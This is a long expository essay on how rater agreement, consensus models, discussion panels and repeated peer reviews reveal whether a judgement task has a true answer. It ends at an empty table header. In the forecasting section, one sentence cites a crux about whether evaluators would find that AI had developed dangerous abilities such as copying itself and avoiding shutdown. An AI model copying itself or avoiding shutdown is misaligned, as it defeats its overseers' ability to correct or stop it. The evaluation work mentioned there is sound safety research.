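Suppose ten readers compare 100 pairs of stories, each with one story about the sea and one about a city. Five readers always choose the sea story and five always choose the city story. The Dawid–Skene model can fit these choices perfectly by treating the sea story as the correct answer in every pair, with five readers always right and five always wrong. It can fit them equally well by treating the city story as correct. If six readers prefer the sea and the model starts from the majority vote, it will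 conclude with near certainty that the sea story is correct in every pair, even though the readers differ only in taste.

Adding item difficulty doesn't solve this. The GLAD model, from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, sets

P(rater gives the correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is higher for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. This is sensible for blurred photographs. On a matter of taste, though, the model would describe any item that splits the raters as difficult. Whether sardines are tasty would come out as a hard question with a correct answer.

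A designer therefore can't treat the model's confidence as evidence that a true answer exists. An 80% probability of "yes" already assumes that there is one true answer and that the error tables are right.

### Looking for one answer key in the pattern of agreement

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers or who knows most. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed *cultural consensus theory*, which estimates the answers and each person's knowledge from how often people agree. The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently given that key, and that each person's *competence*, the probability of knowing an answer instead of guessing it, is the same on every question.

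On true-or-false questions, two people who only guess will match half the time. After correcting for this, their agreement should equal the product of their competences:

2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = D₁ × D₂

Romney and colleagues tested the idea on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Two of the students matched on 34 questions, so the product of their competences is 0.70. A third student matched the first on 27 questions and the second on 25, which gives products of 0.35 and 0.25. Solving the three equations gives competences of 0.99, 0.71 and 0.35. The competences calculated from the answer key were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.35, so the estimates were fairly close for ones made without it. Across all 41 students, the estimates from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those from the answer key.

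If one answer key explains the ratings, one competence score per rater should be enough to reproduce the table of agreement between raters, apart from noise. Factor analysis finds the scores that do this best. Its first *eigenvalue* measures how much of the table those scores account for, and the second measures how much the next-best pattern adds. By the usual rule, the first should be at least three times the second. Every rater should also have a positive score on the first factor, since a negative score would mean that the rater systematically gives the wrong answer.

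The example below has ten raters, and correlations between them stand in for corrected agreement.

| | One group | Two unrelated camps of five | Two opposed camps of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation within a camp** | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Correlation between camps** | 0.22 | 0 | −0.50 |
| **Average correlation** | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| **First eigenvalue** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| **Second eigenvalue** | 0.78 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
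| **Ratio** | 3.9 | 1 | 11 |

The first two panels have the same average correlation, so an ordinary agreement coefficient would hardly distinguish them, but the ratio does. The third panel's ratio is very high because one pattern, sea against city, explains nearly everything. However, half the raters have negative scores, so a designer who checked the ratio but not the signs would wrongly pass the panel.

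Real data have also failed this test. Romney and colleagues applied it to people in a Guatemalan city who had sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed a hot or a cold remedy. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, and everyone had a positive score on the first. For remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first. Analysing the other 12 people separately produced no single factor either. The researchers concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

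But passing the test doesn't make the shared answers true. Of the 24 people who judged contagion, 17 said that polio was not contagious. The model assigned every disease to a category with over 99.99% confidence, so it almost certainly misclassified polio as not contagious. The result is still useful to an anthropologist who wants to know what people believe, but a designer would be wrong to use it as a medical answer key.

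### How the ratio misleads

In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) calculated the ratio for eight sets of ratings on questions with known answers. The table adds the general-knowledge and disease results.

| Question | Raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 41 students | 5.1 |
| **Is this disease contagious?** | 24 people in Guatemala | About 8.6 |
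| **Does this disease need a hot or a cold remedy?** | 23 people in Guatemala | About 1.2 |
| **Is this city the state capital?** | 51 people in an MIT class | 2.76 |
| **Is this city the state capital?** | 32 people at Princeton | 2.62 |
| **Is this city the state capital?** | 33 people in an MIT laboratory | 3.32 |
| **Trivia** | 39 online workers | 2.81 |
| **Is this artwork's price over $30,000?** | 20 MIT students | 2.7 |
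| **Is this artwork's price over $30,000?** | 20 art professionals | 8.92 |
| **Is this skin lesion malignant?** | Two groups of 12 and 13 dermatologists | 10.26 and 6.73 |

Four of the eight sets fall below 3, although every question in them has a correct answer independent of the raters. Professionals and students judged the asking prices of the same artworks, but the professionals' ratio was more than three times the students'. The ratio depends on how much relevant knowledge the raters share, so a low value may mean only that most of them don't know the answer.

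The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second also depends on the size of the study, because noise alone can produce a large second eigenvalue. When there are about as many raters as questions, the largest eigenvalue from noise is roughly four times the average of the eigenvalues after the first. For the 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions, that is about 2.7. The actual second eigenvalue was 2.71, so noise is enough to explain what remains after the first factor. By a similar calculation, the ratios of 2.76 and 2.62 for state capitals could come from raters who shared one answer key but knew so little of it that their answers correlated at under 0.2.

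The designer can simulate ratings from the fitted one-key model, with the same numbers of raters and items, instead of relying on a cut-off of 3. If the real second eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, a single key doesn't fully explain the ratings. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes an alternative to comparing eigenvalues, based on how much the model reduces error.

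McCoy and Prelec found another weakness when they reversed "true" and "false" on half of the questions in each study, which doesn't change what people know. In four of the seven studies, the answers from a version of the cultural consensus model went from fairly accurate to no better than chance. The model includes each rater's tendency to say "true", and the reversal made that tendency look like a tendency to say "false" on half of the questions. A designer can easily run the same check, and should distrust a fitted answer key that changes when only the coding changes.

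### Raters who share a source

Both Dawid–Skene and cultural consensus theory assume that raters err independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model and acknowledges that it simplifies reality. The assumption can fail badly with AI raters. In the earlier example, one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighed two with an accuracy of 0.6. If a single language model with an accuracy of 0.6 answered "no" under six different prompts, the Dawid–Skene calculation would treat the identical answers as independent and favour "no" by 1.5⁶, or 11.4 to 1. That would outweigh the better rater's 9 to 1, although the six answers contain no more information than one. The error would be larger in practice, because Dawid–Skene infers accuracy from agreement and would rate the copies as highly accurate.

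For example, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, prompted a single language model to answer as four personas for each of 20 countries, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole. The personas chose whom a car should spare in 310 crash dilemmas, which the paper describes as having no factual answer. All 20 countries passed the test with each of two underlying models, with median eigenvalue ratios of 23.3 and 22.2.

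Four raters reach a ratio of 3 when pairs agree on only about two-thirds of two-way choices, and these personas agreed on about 95%. Much of that agreement probably came from the shared model, not from the countries. When the researchers gave each panel the profile of a different, randomly chosen country, the smaller model's answers matched the preferences of people in the original country almost as well. The correct profile helped the larger model more on average, but it did better than the random one in only 12 of the 20 countries. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that their personas aren't independent, and they used the ratio for the narrower purpose of checking that each panel had not split into unrelated caricatures.

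Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) gave ten language models questions from the World Values Survey, using six prompts per model for each of ten countries, and compared the answers with those of human respondents. In the more ethnically diverse countries, the first factor explained more of the variance among the models than among people in 10 of 12 subject areas. On science and technology, the models were more uniform than people, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36% of questions in those countries. The 60 sets of answers per country also count as far fewer than 60 independent raters, because each model produced six of them.

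If some items have known answers, the designer can test for independence directly. Romney and colleagues point out that people's answers should correlate under a single key, but that the correlation should almost vanish once each answer is marked right or wrong. Raters who still tend to be wrong on the same items may share a source. (They may also just find the same items hard, so it helps to compare items of similar difficulty.)

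### Allowing more than one answer key

If a single key doesn't fit, the designer can try several. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes a model in which each person belongs to one group and each group has its own answer key. A person's judgement of an item is their group's answer plus an error, which is larger for difficult items and smaller for competent people. The model also adjusts for people who tend to give high scores or use only the ends of the scale. It estimates the number of groups from the data, so it can return a single key if one is enough.

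*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through the Lens of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) applied a related model to a survey in which 2,105 US adults answered 62 questions about AI. It found four answer keys, for groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One group was consistently more positive than the others and another consistently more negative. Groups that differ in this way may be parts of a continuous range, because a model that describes people only by their group has to divide such a range into groups. Higashi found a range of this kind, from figurative to abstract taste.

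Finding four answer keys also doesn't mean that four answers are defensible. Some of the questions were about how responsible it was to use AI for tasks such as answering emergency calls, which depends partly on values. Others were about how large a role AI had already played in spreading misinformation. That question is vague, but it is largely about what has happened, so groups that disagree about it can't all be right.

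Another approach is to examine the distribution of ratings on one item at a time. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied numerical ratings of whether one sentence follows from another. A mixture of several bell curves described the ratings better than a single curve. The disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and varied the amount of context, so they were often more than noise.

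For example, suppose 40 people rate a sentence pair from 0 to 100. Half give ratings around 20 and half around 80, with a standard deviation of 10 in each half. A single curve would be centred on 50, where almost nobody answered. Two curves fit better, raising the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data) by about 18. But two curves would fit at least slightly better even if there were only one group, because they have three more adjustable numbers: a second centre, a second spread and the share of raters in each group. A common criterion, the BIC, corrects for this by subtracting half the natural logarithm of the number of ratings for each extra adjustable number, or 5.5 in total here. The gain of 18 is larger than that, so the BIC favours two curves. If the groups were centred on 35 and 65, the gain would be only about 2 and the BIC would favour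 the single curve even though there were two groups, so small panels can easily miss moderate splits.

Two peaks in the ratings of one item may also come from an ambiguous sentence, like the one about John and Anna being married. The designer should check whether the same raters group together from item to item. If they do, the groups may be using different answer keys. If the groups keep changing, the items are more likely to be ambiguous in separate ways.

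To test a whole dataset, the designer can set aside a tenth of the ratings, fit models with one, two and three answer keys to the rest, and see which model best predicts the ratings set aside. Like the variance comparison by Chew and colleagues, this test shows which description fits the ratings better, but not whether a group with its own key is mistaken.

### When most people are wrong in the same way

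None of these models protects against a mistake that most raters share. In the general-knowledge test, the consensus model got only one question wrong when it used all 41 students' answers. The question was whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most students said "true", but the star was Kirk Douglas, and nothing in the answers showed that the minority knew better.

McCoy and Prelec explain how such a majority can arise among reasonable people. To apply their numbers to the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, suppose 80% of people would have the impression that it is if it were the capital, and 70% would if it weren't, because the city is so well known. Someone who has that impression and considered both answers equally likely beforehand should put the chance of "yes" at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, and answer "yes". The capital is Harrisburg, so 70%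 of people answer wrongly. Adding raters or repeating the question would produce the same wrong majority.

Asking people to predict how others will answer can reveal the hidden answer. Nobody is sure whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so their predictions fall between the 80% who would say "yes" if it were and the 70% who would if it weren't. People who answer "yes" should predict about 75%, and people who answer "no" about 74%. In fact 70% say "yes", so "no" gets 30% of the votes when people expected about 25%. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) therefore proposed choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predict.

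The gap in this example is only 5 percentage points. With 50 raters, the share answering "yes" has a standard error of 6.5 points, so chance could easily hide the gap. In practice, the method still made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, according to MIT. McCoy and Prelec's later statistical version made 27% fewer errors than the majority on 490 questions. Without people's predictions, its results were almost identical to the majority's (a correlation of 0.995), so the improvement came from the predictions.

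*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* also suggests using the principle for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit. That goes beyond the evidence, because the tests used questions with known answers. Like Dawid–Skene, the method picks an answer whether or not there is a fact to find. McCoy and Prelec mention an earlier study in which about half of surveyed students said they would wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus. Those who would wear it predicted that 61% of students would, and those who wouldn't predicted 30%, so the average prediction was about 46%. "Yes" is the surprisingly popular answer because about 50% chose it, more than the predicted 46%, but no answer was correct for everyone.

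## Adding discussion and scrutiny to see whether experts converge

Discussion is useful because a rater who has noticed something that most of the others missed may be able to explain it to them. When a question has a right answer and there is evidence about it, people who see more of the evidence and hear each other's reasons should move towards the same answer.

Suppose two graders disagree about a dark spot on a retinal photograph. One puts the chance that it is a microaneurysm at 80% and the other at 20%. A colleague then shows them that the spot appears in the same place on photographs of other patients, as dust on the lens would. Each grader should update by the rule

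new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the spot were a microaneurysm than if it were dust. If the repeated spot is 50 times more likely with dust, the strength is 1/50. The first grader's odds fall from 4 to 0.08 and the second's from 0.25 to 0.005, which correspond to probabilities of about 7% and 0.5%. They started 60 percentage points apart and end about 7 apart.

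This works only if the evidence is strong and the graders agree on how strong it is. People can also end up agreeing when there is no right answer. Readers may like a story less after learning that it borrowed its ending from a film, or they may give in because they are outnumbered.

### Ways to structure the discussion

| Format | How people exchange reasons | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Delphi rounds** | They answer questionnaires, and a facilitator passes on a summary of the answers and reasons | After a fixed number of rounds, or when everyone agrees |
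| **Adjudication** | They rate alone, then discuss the disputed items | When they reach consensus |
| **Moderated discussion** | They talk directly, and a moderator keeps order | With a vote or a joint verdict |
| **Adversarial collaboration** | Opponents design a test of their rival predictions together | With the result of the test |

Some projects also use "adjudication" to mean that a senior rater settles each dispute. The resulting label is usable, but it doesn't show that the experts converged, because it is one person's opinion.

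*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reviews several choices about how to run a discussion that affect what agreement means. Delphi participants are anonymous and never meet, so nobody can defer to the most senior participant. But the facilitator filters out reasons that seem irrelevant, and could discard one that matters. In a study of jurors that the paper cites, requiring a unanimous verdict produced more conflict and more changes of mind. It also left jurors more confident in the verdict, but that doesn't mean the verdict was more accurate. Time limits tended to reduce the number of arguments and polarise the discussion.

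A discussion meant to test whether a task has a fact of the matter should leave raters free to keep disagreeing. Raters should record an answer before they talk, give their final answer in private, and be able to call the item irresolvable. Otherwise they will appear to converge on any kind of task.

Adversarial collaboration goes further than discussion because it produces new evidence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. They rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced view. One reported that a choice in their own team's analysis had caused part of the contradiction with an existing model. Nobody from an abandoned project replied, so opponents in general are probably less willing to change their minds than these scholars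 were.

### Crowdworkers discussing sarcasm and facts

Schaekermann and colleagues also ran an experiment with two tasks. In the factual task, workers saw an official definition and decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. In the other, they decided without a definition whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. Earlier raters had split three to two on every review.

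The 316 workers first labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported each answer. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with at least one other. Members chatted under invented names in two rounds and had to write at least one comment in each. Each member then chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement, before seeing the others' final answers. Some workers dropped out, which left 308 groups to analyse: 206 with three active members and 102 with two members who disagreed.

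Workers judged 25 sentences with known answers more accurately after discussion than before it, on a score that falls both when a worker wrongly says "yes" and when a worker misses a true "yes". Another 24 people reconsidered their answers without discussion, and 26 more did so after seeing that others disagreed. Neither group improved detectably, so exchanging reasons probably helped more than reconsidering did. However, the comparison leaves out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable", which would make discussion look more helpful than it was if workers used that option for the hardest sentences.

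The researchers counted a dispute as resolved if every group member privately chose the same one of the two labels. The table converts the results of their statistical model into multipliers on the odds of agreement. For example, if the odds would otherwise be 3 to 1 (75%), a multiplier of 0.12 reduces them to about 0.35 to 1 (26%).

| Difference between groups | Odds of agreement multiplied by |
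|---|---|
| **Everyone called the case subjective, not nobody** | 0.12 |
| **Everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, not nobody** | 0.23 |
| **Everyone blamed contradictory evidence, not nobody** | 0.23 |
| **Members wrote equal amounts, instead of one writing almost nothing** | 0.23 |
| **Three members, not two** | 0.51 |
| **Sarcasm task, not factual task** | 1.8 (not statistically significant) |

Sarcasm disputes were at least as likely to end in agreement as factual ones. The 1.8 compares disputes that workers attributed to the same causes. Workers attributed sarcasm disputes to fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence more often, and accounting for that would make disputes in the two tasks roughly equally likely to end in agreement.

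This is a problem for using group agreement to identify factual tasks. The workers may have agreed because the researchers offered 50 cents for each case the whole group got right. Another possible explanation is that sarcasm is less subjective than the researchers assumed, since a reviewer either meant the praise or didn't, and a group can find clues in the text. For example, one worker reread a review and realised that the whole thing was a joke.

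The workers' own explanations predicted agreement better than the type of task did. But they gave these explanations after the discussion, so a worker could have called a case subjective because the group was still arguing. Workers also did not call sarcasm cases subjective significantly more often than factual ones. A designer can ask raters whether a case is subjective to find out which disputes are likely to last, but not to decide whether the task has a fact of the matter. It makes sense to ask both before and after the discussion.

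Groups agreed less often when their members wrote similar amounts. On the factual task, when groups reached agreement, their answer was more likely to be correct if members had contributed unequally. We would expect the opposite if one talkative member were wearing the others down. Perhaps the person who wrote the most had found the decisive detail, or perhaps members wrote equal amounts because neither side was giving way. Groups were less likely to agree on the correct answer when their members said that a case needed more expertise, perhaps because nobody in the group had the missing knowledge.

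Schaekermann and colleagues looked for conformity in the groups that began split two to one. These groups adopted the majority's answer about half the time, and the researchers conclude that their design discouraged *groupthink*, the tendency to go along with the group. But the other half includes groups that stayed divided, so lone dissenters may still have joined the majority much more often than they won it over. Even that wouldn't prove conformity, because on a factual question the majority is usually more likely to be right.

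### Why agreement between panels is stronger evidence

A group can agree because of the evidence, a forceful member or a wish to finish. If several groups discuss the same items without contact, a forceful member in one can't influence the others, so agreement between groups is stronger evidence that something about the item led them to their answer.

But panels can also match just because each one adopts the view most of its members started with. Suppose 70% of people initially think a review is sarcastic. Two people chosen at random would give the same answer 58% of the time. If people were instead put into panels of three, and the minority always gave in, every panel would reach agreement and two panels would give the same answer 66% of the time. With panels of nine, the figure would be 82%. The rate rises because larger panels are more likely to start with the same majority, even though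 nobody has learned anything.

If the panels' final answers match each other more often than their initial majorities did, the discussion did more than enforce the majority view. Panels in which a minority persuaded the others are the most informative, because conformity would have favored the majority's answer. If minorities defending the same answer win in many panels, there is probably a good argument for it.

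Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 groups discuss each of the ten most ambiguous texts in each task, which is close to the ideal design. They analysed whether the members of each group agreed, but not whether different groups reached the same answer about a text. If eight groups had settled on "sarcastic" and eight on "not sarcastic", all 16 discussions would have counted as resolved.

### One grader, a vote and a consensus in diabetic retinopathy

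Researchers have compared individual judgement, voting and discussion as ways to grade diabetic eye disease, and checked whether a second panel reaches the same consensus as the first. Individual specialists differ most when an eye is diseased. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists in Poland screened 335 sets of images. All three agreed on the grades for only two of the 36 patients with more than mild disease.

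Krause and colleagues compared several kinds of grade with the consensus that a panel of three retina specialists reached through discussion. Three ophthalmologists outside the panel graded the same 1,813 images.

| Source of the grade | Moderate or worse disease found | Weighted kappa with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| **One specialist from the panel** | 74–82% | 0.80–0.91 |
| **Majority vote of the three specialists** | 88% | 0.91 |
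| **One ophthalmologist outside the panel** | 75–76% | 0.80–0.84 |
| **Majority vote of the three ophthalmologists** | 84% | 0.87 |

Majority votes did better than individuals in both groups, and discussion then changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 images. It raised the grade on 97 of these, including 80 where the majority had seen no disease, and lowered it on 16. The specialists discussed only images they disagreed on, so in each of those 80 cases one dissenter must have persuaded two colleagues who had seen a healthy eye. We would expect this if the dissenter could point to a tiny lesion that the others had missed, but conformity can't easily explain it.

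The specialists might still have talked each other into seeing too much disease, and a second panel can help to check this. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and the other four reviewed disputed images remotely, taking turns until they agreed. The remote panels' weighted kappas for agreement with the in-person panel were 0.921, 0.943, 0.948 and 0.963. Such close agreement would be unlikely if each panel had only followed its most forceful member, unless those members already agreed.

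Two of the remote panels also graded individual features of each image, such as lesions. They needed fewer rounds to reach consensus than the two that discussed only the overall grade. A dispute about a lesion that everyone can look at is probably easier to settle than one about what "moderate" means.

These kappas are higher than they would be if all disagreements counted equally, because they weight each disagreement by the square of its size. Confusing neighbouring grades counts one-sixteenth as much as confusing a healthy eye with the most severe grade. The specialists' majority vote had a kappa of 0.91 even though it missed about one in eight of the more serious cases. Panels that agree with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.96 could therefore still differ on a fair number of borderline eyes.

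Discussion may also account for only part of the agreement. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale by three methods: a single reader, a majority vote, and two readers with a senior reader to settle disputes. They then repeated each method from start to finish. All three had a weighted kappa above 0.8 between the first run and the second, and the majority vote, which involves no discussion, had the highest. But the majority vote also left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other methods. If those were the hardest eyes, leaving them out would have raised its agreement.

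Domalpally and colleagues' readers were all experienced staff at one reading centre. Even if such readers never discuss an image, they may share years of training, so two panels of them could make the same mistake. A single teacher can have a similar effect. In the study by Riotto and colleagues, a senior specialist settled two trainees' disagreements every week, so the trainees may have learned to see the disease more accurately or just to grade as that specialist does. Training another pair under a different specialist and comparing the two pairs would help to show which.

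Panels with different training would still share the written scale, and their agreement may come from that scale. Independent panels are therefore better at ruling out group pressure and personal taste than at separating a fact from a convention. The designer can partly separate the two by comparing parts of the task. If the panels agree on which lesions are present but draw the line between "moderate" and "severe" in different places, the presence of lesions is more likely to be an independent fact than the severity grade.

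### When months of discussion change little

People may also fail to converge on a question that has an answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for well-argued explanations.

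One tournament question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. That will either happen or not, regardless of anyone's opinion. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives median forecasts of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

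Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

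Discussion can help forecasters. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites two studies in which discussion made teams of human experts more accurate. Karger and colleagues suspect that discussion failed here because people look for evidence that supports their existing view when nobody is likely to prove them wrong soon. They note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

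In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
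|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start** | 25% | 0.10% |
| **The same, at the end** | 20% | 0.12% |
| **Powerful AI by 2100** | 88% | 90% |
| **Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years** | 40% | 30% |
| **Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future** | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap narrowed by about 5 percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming and might eventually do great harm, but disagreed about how soon.

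They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted. In terms of the updating rule, the groups had different starting odds and disagreed about the strength of the evidence.

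Even if they had agreed on how strong the evidence was, discussion could have widened the gap. If one person starts at 25% and another at 0.10%, evidence that multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by ten should move the first to 77% and the second to only about 1%. They would then be 76 percentage points apart instead of 25. The second person would need evidence that multiplied the odds by about 1,000 just to reach 50%, and eight weeks of discussion is very unlikely to supply that when the participants already know the main arguments.

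So experts' failure to converge is weak evidence that a question has no answer, especially when they have little evidence to go on. The institute had also chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, so their failure to change their views is a poor guide to experts in general.

The collaboration did produce something a designer could use, a set of *cruxes*. These were questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap. Still, both sides could name observations that would change their minds, whereas people who disagree about Matisse and Picasso may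 be unable to name any.

Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. People may reasonably treat a colleague's change of view as evidence, but a few influential converts could then bring a whole group into agreement. This is another reason to compare panels that have no contact with each other.

### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

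By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Four of those were about AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics)** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
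| **Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects)** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts)** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Neither group was cautious about all technology, since both expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had achieved by 2024.

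These results also show a limit of using separate groups as a check. If the designer had asked each group for a yes-or-no answer, both would have wrongly said "no" to all four AI results. The two groups had been in the same tournament, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a separate experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while superforecasters' were still too low.

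Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, so a designer can benefit from combining opinions even when participants can't persuade each other. But individuals did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, and their accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The early results therefore give little reason to trust one side over the other on the long-term questions that divided them.

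## Running a review panel twice and comparing its scores with later success

Scientific peer review is a good setting for comparing panels with each other and with later events. Conference organisers can send the same papers to two independent committees, count how often their decisions differ, and look up years later what became of the papers. The organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, have twice sent papers to two committees in this way.

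### The 2014 experiment

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked back at the 2014 conference they had chaired. They had randomly split the reviewers into two committees and assigned a random tenth or so of the 1,678 submissions to both. Each of these papers had at least three reviewers per committee and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and takes part in the decision. The committees completed the process for 166 papers.

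| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so kappa is 1 − 0.26 / 0.39, or about 0.33.

The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the other committee had made the decisions, compared with about three-quarters if both had chosen at random. Because so few papers were accepted, Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the share staying the same could be anywhere from 38% to 64%.

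### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 the conference was receiving more than 9,000 submissions a year, and many researchers thought its decisions had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees that any paper was duplicated. Both committees accepted 99 papers, exactly one committee accepted 203, and neither accepted 580. They disagreed on 23.0% of papers, and kappa was about 0.34. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The results show no sign that growth had made decisions less consistent.

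The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Neither committee rejected these papers, though both might well have. Excluding them raises the disagreement to 26.6%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. Area chairs had marked which accepted papers they were willing to reject and which rejected papers they were willing to accept.

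| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would turn down | The same, if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only those picked out as highlights** | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| **All except the acceptances that chairs would drop** | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| **The actual decisions** | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| **Also the rejections that chairs would accept** | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

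The decisions would have been more arbitrary if the committees had been more selective. One committee picked 29 papers as highlights and the other picked 25, but they had only three in common, when chance alone would have produced about one. Highlights also had to interest a broad audience, which may be a more subjective test. Accepting more papers would have reduced the arbitrariness less than the third column suggests, because the improvement over chance is 35% in both of the last two rows.

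After announcing the results, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. The chairs commented on 99 of these 203 papers. In 48% of answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

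Some of the splits were about facts, where one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In others, expert reviewers disagreed about how much a contribution was worth. The chairs' answers are a rough guide at best, because people tend to defend decisions they have already made and both sides commented on only 18 papers.

### What could explain the split decisions

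Reviewers may have disagreed because they were tired or unfamiliar with the topic, or because many papers were so close to the cut-off that tiny differences decided the outcome. Or they may have agreed about what a paper achieved but given different weights to novelty, rigour and usefulness. More careful reviewing would not remove a disagreement about weights, so the organisers need data that can distinguish these explanations.

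| Explanation | Data to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
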